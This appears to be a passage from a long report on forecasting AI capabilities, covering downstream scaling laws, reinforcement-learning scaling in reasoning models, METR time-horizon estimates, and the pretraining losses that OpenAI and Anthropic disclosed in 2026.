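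They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually three months long, within the range of compute already covered. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The gap was larger on MATH, where the limit kept rising, and to a lesser extent on IFEval. By their estimate, the highest score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the oldest and newest models in the data. An early curve would have been useless for predicting the later models' scores, because developers had found better ways to train for mathematics.

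### Learning to forecast from past runs

Hu and colleagues trained their forecasting network, which uses no formula, on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text. The network uses a model's scores from the first fifth of its training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss.

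The network also worked fairly well on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks it had not been trained on. Its forecast ranges, meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, did so 77.6% of the time. In 76.6% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

An error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores vary little. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from the training data would have been off by only 3.9. The network helped far more on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, where its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for guessing the average.

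General language models have not done well at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that none of the forecasters it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better across all its sources than repeating the last observed value. When a curve had gone flat, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an improvement 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a small network built to extend learning curves. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol background information about the run made its forecasts worse.

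The table compares how far each forecast reached and how accurate it was.

| Forecast | Data behind it | How far it reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, loss | OpenAI's smaller models | 10,000 times the compute | small, no figure given |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, HumanEval | OpenAI's smaller models | 1,000 times | small for most groups, no figure given |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | small runs and Llama 2 | 3,800 times | slightly too low on ARC Challenge |
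| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 runs | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Ruan and colleagues | 47 public models | about 450 times, given the new model's standard scores | much smaller than with compute alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 7,000 public models | the next period, at similar compute | within 2 points of the intended share on four of six tests |
| Hu and colleagues | 144 public runs | from the first fifth of a run to its end | 1.99 points on average |

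The forecasts that extrapolate furthest from small training runs have the least published evidence, and the errors measured over dozens of tasks all come from short extrapolations.

### Why other researchers found little regularity

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They checked whether the score on each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

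Gadre and colleagues had used the same results to argue that downstream performance is predictable. The two papers address different questions. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error over 17 of the tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out in an average. They also added a run with about 1/24 of that model's compute to improve the forecast. A developer can use such an average to predict whether a model will be better in general, but not to predict one particular ability.

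Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. One BIG-Bench task in the collection has only 103 questions, so if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. For ARC Challenge, with 2,376 questions in this set-up, the standard error is about 1 point. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, dropped scores close to chance and used a single training mixture, all of which should make the curves smoother.

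Whether a task counts as regular also depends on which curve shapes a researcher accepts. Lourie and colleagues classify a task as irregular if its scores stay flat and then climb, because a straight line doesn't fit them, though an S-curve may fit quite well. That curve is still hard to extend if all the known scores lie on the flat part.

Similar set-ups can also give different trends. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure the loss can change the result too. On CoQA, models trained on a collection called RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 when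 the researchers measured loss on web text, and worse when they measured it on program code.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) shows that the best forecasting method can differ even between two closely related tests. The task was to predict the later scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from earlier in its training. On ARC Challenge, a curve based on loss was off by 13 points and one based on a substitute measure by 2. On ARC Easy, which has simpler questions of the same kind, the loss curve was off by 0.1 points and the substitute by 5.

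Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may solve some of these problems, and their data come from only two projects with fairly small models. Their advice to check each test separately seems right. Forecasts within a few points are realistic when the benchmark is familiar, the training recipe is fixed and the models already score above chance. If any of these conditions is missing, the average error from another study is a poor guide to how wrong the forecast will be.

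### What such forecasts leave out

A forecast requires a set of scores on a test. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen public models are usually enough to fit a curve, so forecasting scores on a new test takes less work. But if the test is so hard that all of those models score zero, forecasters have no trend to fit. Many of the tests in these studies are instead too easy for the best models. Those models had nearly reached the ceiling of ARC Challenge by 2023, so a developer can no longer learn much about a stronger model by forecasting its score on that test.

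Benchmark scores are also a poor substitute for usefulness. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it performs on a particular set of problems, and that changing the names in an arithmetic question can shift a model's score drastically. OpenAI had people compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 user-submitted prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. None of the published forecasts covered this kind of comparison. Most also stop at the end of pretraining, but later training, especially reinforcement learning, can change the scores a great deal.

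The most serious gap in OpenAI's method is that it cannot forecast a dangerous ability that smaller models never show, even though OpenAI called forecasting an important part of safety that gets too little attention. A developer can sometimes get around this by sampling far more answers. If a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a few hundred thousand attempts give a rough estimate of its success rate. This is practical for HumanEval, where a computer can check every program, but not when an expert has to judge whether each set of instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work. For such risks, OpenAI had more than 50 experts test GPT-4 itself, which could reveal an ability only after the company had trained a model that had it.

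## Reasoning models and the scaling of reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. After pretraining, OpenAI trained it with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), which made it much better at mathematics and programming.

### What o1 added

Developers had used RL on chat models before, mainly to produce answers that people liked. For o1, the rewards came from problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI published no details of the training, but other developers have since described theirs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a procedure for mathematics that is fairly typical:

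1. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt is a long piece of reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and gives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5.
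4. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

Nobody has to mark the steps of the reasoning. But if all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they use these up as the model improves.

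OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for top American high school math students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a separate scoring program raised it to 93%.

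Extra attempts also helped in programming. A version of o1 with further training scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. On some ordinary writing tasks, however, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

### Two curves without numbers

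OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used in RL training and the other against the compute used to answer each question. In both, accuracy rose in a fairly straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) worked out from the spacing that each axis covered a factor of about 100. A later OpenAI graph, for o1 and its successor o3, covered a factor of 10,000 in training compute.

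| What OpenAI increased | Range of compute | AIME accuracy | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL training, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | about 16 points |
| RL training, o1 and o3 (another version of the exam) | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | about 16 points |
| Reasoning per answer, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | about 30 points |

Without the numbers, readers could not tell how much either kind of compute cost. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two axes must cover very different amounts, since a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training once but not on every answer. The quantity on the axis is also partly a guess. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that the later graph probably shows RL compute alone, because the weakest version of o1 on it had 1/10,000 of o3's compute and still scored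 about 25%, which would be very unlikely if pretraining had been cut by the same factor.

A logarithmic axis also makes a steep rise in compute look like steady progress, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains. Users soon noticed how slow longer reasoning was. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

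### An S-shaped law for RL

The o1 graphs suggested that RL might be as predictable as pretraining, but outsiders had no data with which to check. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, carried out the first large study, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems from the same set that they had kept out of training. They fitted

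R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B = 2, close to the value for the final recipe, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). The exponents in pretraining are far smaller, around 0.05 to 0.1. An RL run of this kind therefore improves quickly and then levels off at a ceiling that may be far below 100%.

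For their main test, the researchers trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The fit put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, or 74% if they left out more of the early points. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run to forecast its performance up to 45,000 GPU-hours, with similar success.

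These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate much less far than the best ones for pretraining. They extend a run to two or three times the compute already used on it, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from separate models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Khatri and colleagues also had no formula for how the ceiling depends on model size or the amount of pretraining, which they left to future work.

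### What raises the ceiling

The study was meant mainly to help developers choose between training methods. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the researchers treated differences smaller than that as noise.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe, but hardly changed in the final one |
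| A newer formula for updating the parameters (CISPO in place of DAPO) | much higher ceiling in the basic recipe; in the final one, a similar ceiling but faster progress |
| Room for 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | much higher ceiling; it passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute |
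| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | almost none |
| More attempts per problem but fewer problems | almost none |

The arithmetic matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small rounding differences between the two distort the updates. The first two rows also show that a method's effect on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it.

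Small batches and short attempts look better early in training but fall behind later. A laboratory that compares methods using short runs could therefore easily pick the wrong one, much as small datasets made the wrong method look better in Banko and Brill's study. The fitted curve is supposed to prevent this by estimating the ceiling early, but some methods become unstable before they reach it. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

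Few universities could do this kind of work. At $2 per GPU-hour, the typical cloud price Epoch AI uses for older chips, the study would have cost at least $800,000. Khatri and colleagues write that the lack of reliable small-scale tests "sidelines most of the academic community".

### Later results on RL scaling

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, gives a detailed account of RL on a much larger model. The model is a mixture-of-experts with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens and used no text written by other models, so it began RL without having seen any examples of machine reasoning. Over thousands of training steps, its scores in mathematics, science and programming rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

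This steady rise is consistent with the S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. The rise must slow eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas and finds that both fit the available data almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most researchers have. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, where training was noisier. So a developer can often predict the next part of a run without knowing where scores will level off.

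There may be no general scaling law for RL. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model does, but in RL the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws for model size, data and performance to agents trained on the game Craftax. The fits were accurate, but the best results for each level of compute didn't follow one straight line throughout training, and the study argues against the idea that scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL tasks. A game is quite different from a set of mathematics problems, but the best evidence for RL laws comes from mathematics, and developers now apply RL to far more varied work.

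### The acceleration of 2024

Reasoning models also disrupted forecasts of overall AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low within a year.

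April 2024 is five months before OpenAI announced o1, so the date matches the arrival of reasoning models only roughly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three measures (the ECI, the time horizons described below, and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

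The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have concentrated on in RL. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to reveal a change. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

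### Time horizons and their revisions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first has skilled people do each task, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits

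probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do half of everything a professional does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are unusually well specified, and that the human times are closer to those of a new employee than of somebody who knows the project. The horizon also depends heavily on the reliability required. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the length of task it could complete 80% of the time was only a little over one hour.

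METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
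| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year greatly affects a forecast. The new tasks also made recent progress look faster, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new collection is better but probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had measured human times for only five of the collection's 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

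METR revised its estimates again in March, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists many other choices that affect the estimates for the strongest models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because that removes a few machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success can only improve the model's record, but it lowers the horizon to 9 hours because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

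The speedup since 2024 is too large to come from these choices, but precise forecasts based on it are of little use. At the older pace, the best horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher already thought by March that their forecasts from the start of the year were much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

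### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Ord argues that developers got the gains from RL with little compute and can't repeat them. On the AIME, a tenfold increase in RL compute raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning length, so matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would take 10,000 times as much RL. Other estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in reasoning. Combining these ratios, Ord concludes that RL would have to grow a million-fold to match one such step.

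This was practical at first because RL was a small part of total training compute. The table follows Ord's illustration, in which o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| equal | 2 | 1.8 times |
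| ten times | 11 | 5.5 times |

In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL. After that, further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer. Epoch AI's forecast from earlier in 2025 was milder. It expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year and then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Progress might then slow.

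Reinforcement learning (RL) was briefly open to smaller developers because it took relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 12 days on one V100 chip. Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model about as good as o1, Epoch AI estimates that RL cost around $1 million.

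The million-fold figure is much weaker, since it multiplies rough ratios taken mostly from graphs without numbers. Ord supports it by noting that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, because a whole attempt receives only a single score. But a constant difference in information per FLOP moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it less steep, so it can explain why RL needs so much compute but not why each tenfold increase in compute should bring so little improvement.

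Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that better methods can make the curve steeper. In Khatri's comparison, the final recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used earlier method. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but finds that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Such figures may overstate the ability of smaller models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

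Results from 2026 count against Ord's broader conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. METR's time-horizon estimate for the best model rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 the following February, and then to at least 16. Progress was not always that fast. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the straight trend of its earlier models on the company's own version of the ECI. But even that trend is steady improvement, at a time when Ord's argument implied that more compute would yield much less. These results don't show that RL alone became more productive, because developers also improved pretraining and don't disclose how they divide their compute.

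### Gains at equal pretraining loss

One way to separate the effect of RL from that of pretraining is to compare models that predict text equally well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on the ECI and GPT-4o 127. An earlier version of the index gave about 147 and 128. A forecast based only on loss would have predicted the same score for both. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, and the 22-point difference is more than the whole frontier now gains in a year. Much of the difference came from RL, including the longer reasoning that RL made useful.

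Additional pretraining produced smaller gains at around that time. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI increased pretraining tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model. In Epoch AI's earlier table, GPT-4.5 scored 137, while o1, released two months before it, scored 142.

Pretraining still affects how much RL can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that when models with different amounts of pretraining received the same RL compute, those with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better afterward. Pretraining loss was a better predictor of performance after extensive RL than of performance before it. This suggests that a developer could forecast a reasoning model's performance from its pretraining loss and RL compute, at least for one training recipe.

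*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated how fast models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. The question had become urgent because OpenAI had proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, using text published after their training, and corrected for their different vocabularies. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

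At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gains at equal loss were about 52% of the total, or between 35% and 75% allowing for error. At 6.9 points a year, scores would rise by about 6 points in 11 months, far less than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. That 22-point gap includes the one-time jump from adding reasoning, while all of Ivanov's models could already reason.

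The 52% covers everything that improved apart from the loss, including fine-tuning, longer answers and training on the output of stronger models as well as RL. Developers of open-weight models can copy reasoning from the leading closed models by training on their output, but the leading developers have nobody ahead of them to copy. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leaders, especially if a cap on loss led them to put much more effort into RL.

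## The pretraining losses OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI published its proposal to cap perplexity together with a record of its pretraining losses, which it had previously kept secret. Anthropic released a similar record twelve days later. The figures are directly relevant to a debate that began in late 2024, when many people in the industry came to believe that pretraining had stalled.

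### The belief in a stall

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December he compared training text to a fossil fuel, since there is only one internet, and said that pretraining in its familiar form would end.

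OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Many users liked the model's writing, but cheaper reasoning models beat it in mathematics and programming, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API within five months.

The most common explanation for the stall was the shortage of fresh text. Another was the high cost of lowering the loss further under a power law. RL also offered quicker gains for less money at the time, so even a company that still believed in pretraining had a reason to spend on RL instead. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were about to enact or revise AI laws that largely assumed more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI.

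Outsiders had no good way to settle the question. They could see prices and benchmark scores, but those scores also depend on everything a developer does after pretraining.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, broke with this secrecy in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had produced new mathematics.

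Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a coding program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. The loss therefore determines the size of the compressed file. A million tokens of code take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99, 164 at 0.91, and 137 at 0.76.

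The table adds figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
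| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving and had merely become boring. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reads the earlier part of the curve differently, noting that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. It concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3.

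The people who saw a stall were therefore largely right about the models OpenAI was selling, but wrong to expect the stall to last. GPT-4.5's loss was 3% below GPT-4o's, so a lower loss was already possible in early 2025. OpenAI's preference for base models that were cheap to run probably explains much of the stall, although the company has not published their sizes.

The losses may look flatter than they should because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for this change. If the new method divides the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.938 per token instead of 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.034, whereas the published figures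 show almost none.

### The change in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, excluding its unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The model that produced new mathematics had a loss 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. A drop of that size would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

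The steeper line covers only about nine months, so its slope is much less certain than the other line's. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis allows for a speedup of 4 to 10 times.

Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI had tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones, so they could have improved more on this sample than on text in general. OpenAI also admits the sample is small. Ivanov provides some evidence against the worry about code. His losses for open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly, and his estimate of progress at equal loss hardly depended on which he used. But he did not test whether OpenAI's curve would bend in the same place on other text.

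If the change is real, it could have come from larger training runs, better training methods, better data, or some combination. The published losses don't show which. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If models from 2025 and 2026 fell on a single curve, more compute would explain the drop. If the newer models had much lower losses than the older ones at the same compute, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

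AI systems may themselves have sped up the research, but this is hard for outsiders to establish, even with special access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

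Capability scores and pretraining loss also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI dates the faster growth in capability scores to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI when the loss began to fall faster in 2026. Someone predicting capability from the losses alone would have missed the acceleration in 2024 and wrongly expected one in 2026.

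### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the disclosure a valuable contribution and released Anthropic's pretraining losses in return. 机器之心 lists the values.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
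|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
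| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, though the change was smaller than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, a little over twice as fast. This may overstate the speedup, because the second figure compares a released model with one that Anthropic was still using only internally. Still, losses fell faster in the same year at two companies with different models and different test text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's sample of code produced the whole effect.

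The score doesn't rise by a fixed amount for a given drop in loss. The loss fell by 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the score rose by 4.7 points. The loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, between Fable 5.2 and the November model, and the score rose by 6.9 points.

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the companies measured them on different text. Anthropic's vocabulary also divides each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), which lowers the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good. Dividing the total loss on a text by its number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, provided both companies use the same text. The capability scores are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models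 in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public can use them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, surprised many people by disclosing that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far less. For comparison, 10²⁶ FLOP is 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model. Kaplan wrote that better methods had improved models so quickly that total training compute was now a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss. He thought a company could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

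### Why scaling laws did not foretell the change

A scaling law gives the loss that a particular method will reach with a given amount of compute. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it had already chosen the method and the budget. To forecast the loss in a particular year, a researcher also has to know what budgets and methods developers will have by then, and the law does not predict either.

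Improvements in method are easiest to include as a multiplier on compute:

L = L∞ + A · (kC)^(−α).

Here k is the efficiency of the current method relative to the one used to fit the law. If k is 3, the current method reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with three times the compute. The product kC is often called effective compute.

An example with invented constants shows how large the change of 2026 may have been. Suppose the floor is 0.5, the exponent is 0.15 and a developer's best model has a loss of 0.88. Lowering the loss by 0.022 in a year takes about 1.5 times as much effective compute, while lowering it by 0.156 takes about 34 times as much. If training compute grew fourfold that year, better methods and data would have to provide the remaining factor of 8.5. The real constants for OpenAI's code are not public, and better data could change the floor or the exponent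 as well as k. But the example shows why lowering the loss seven times as fast can require much more than seven times the growth in effective compute.

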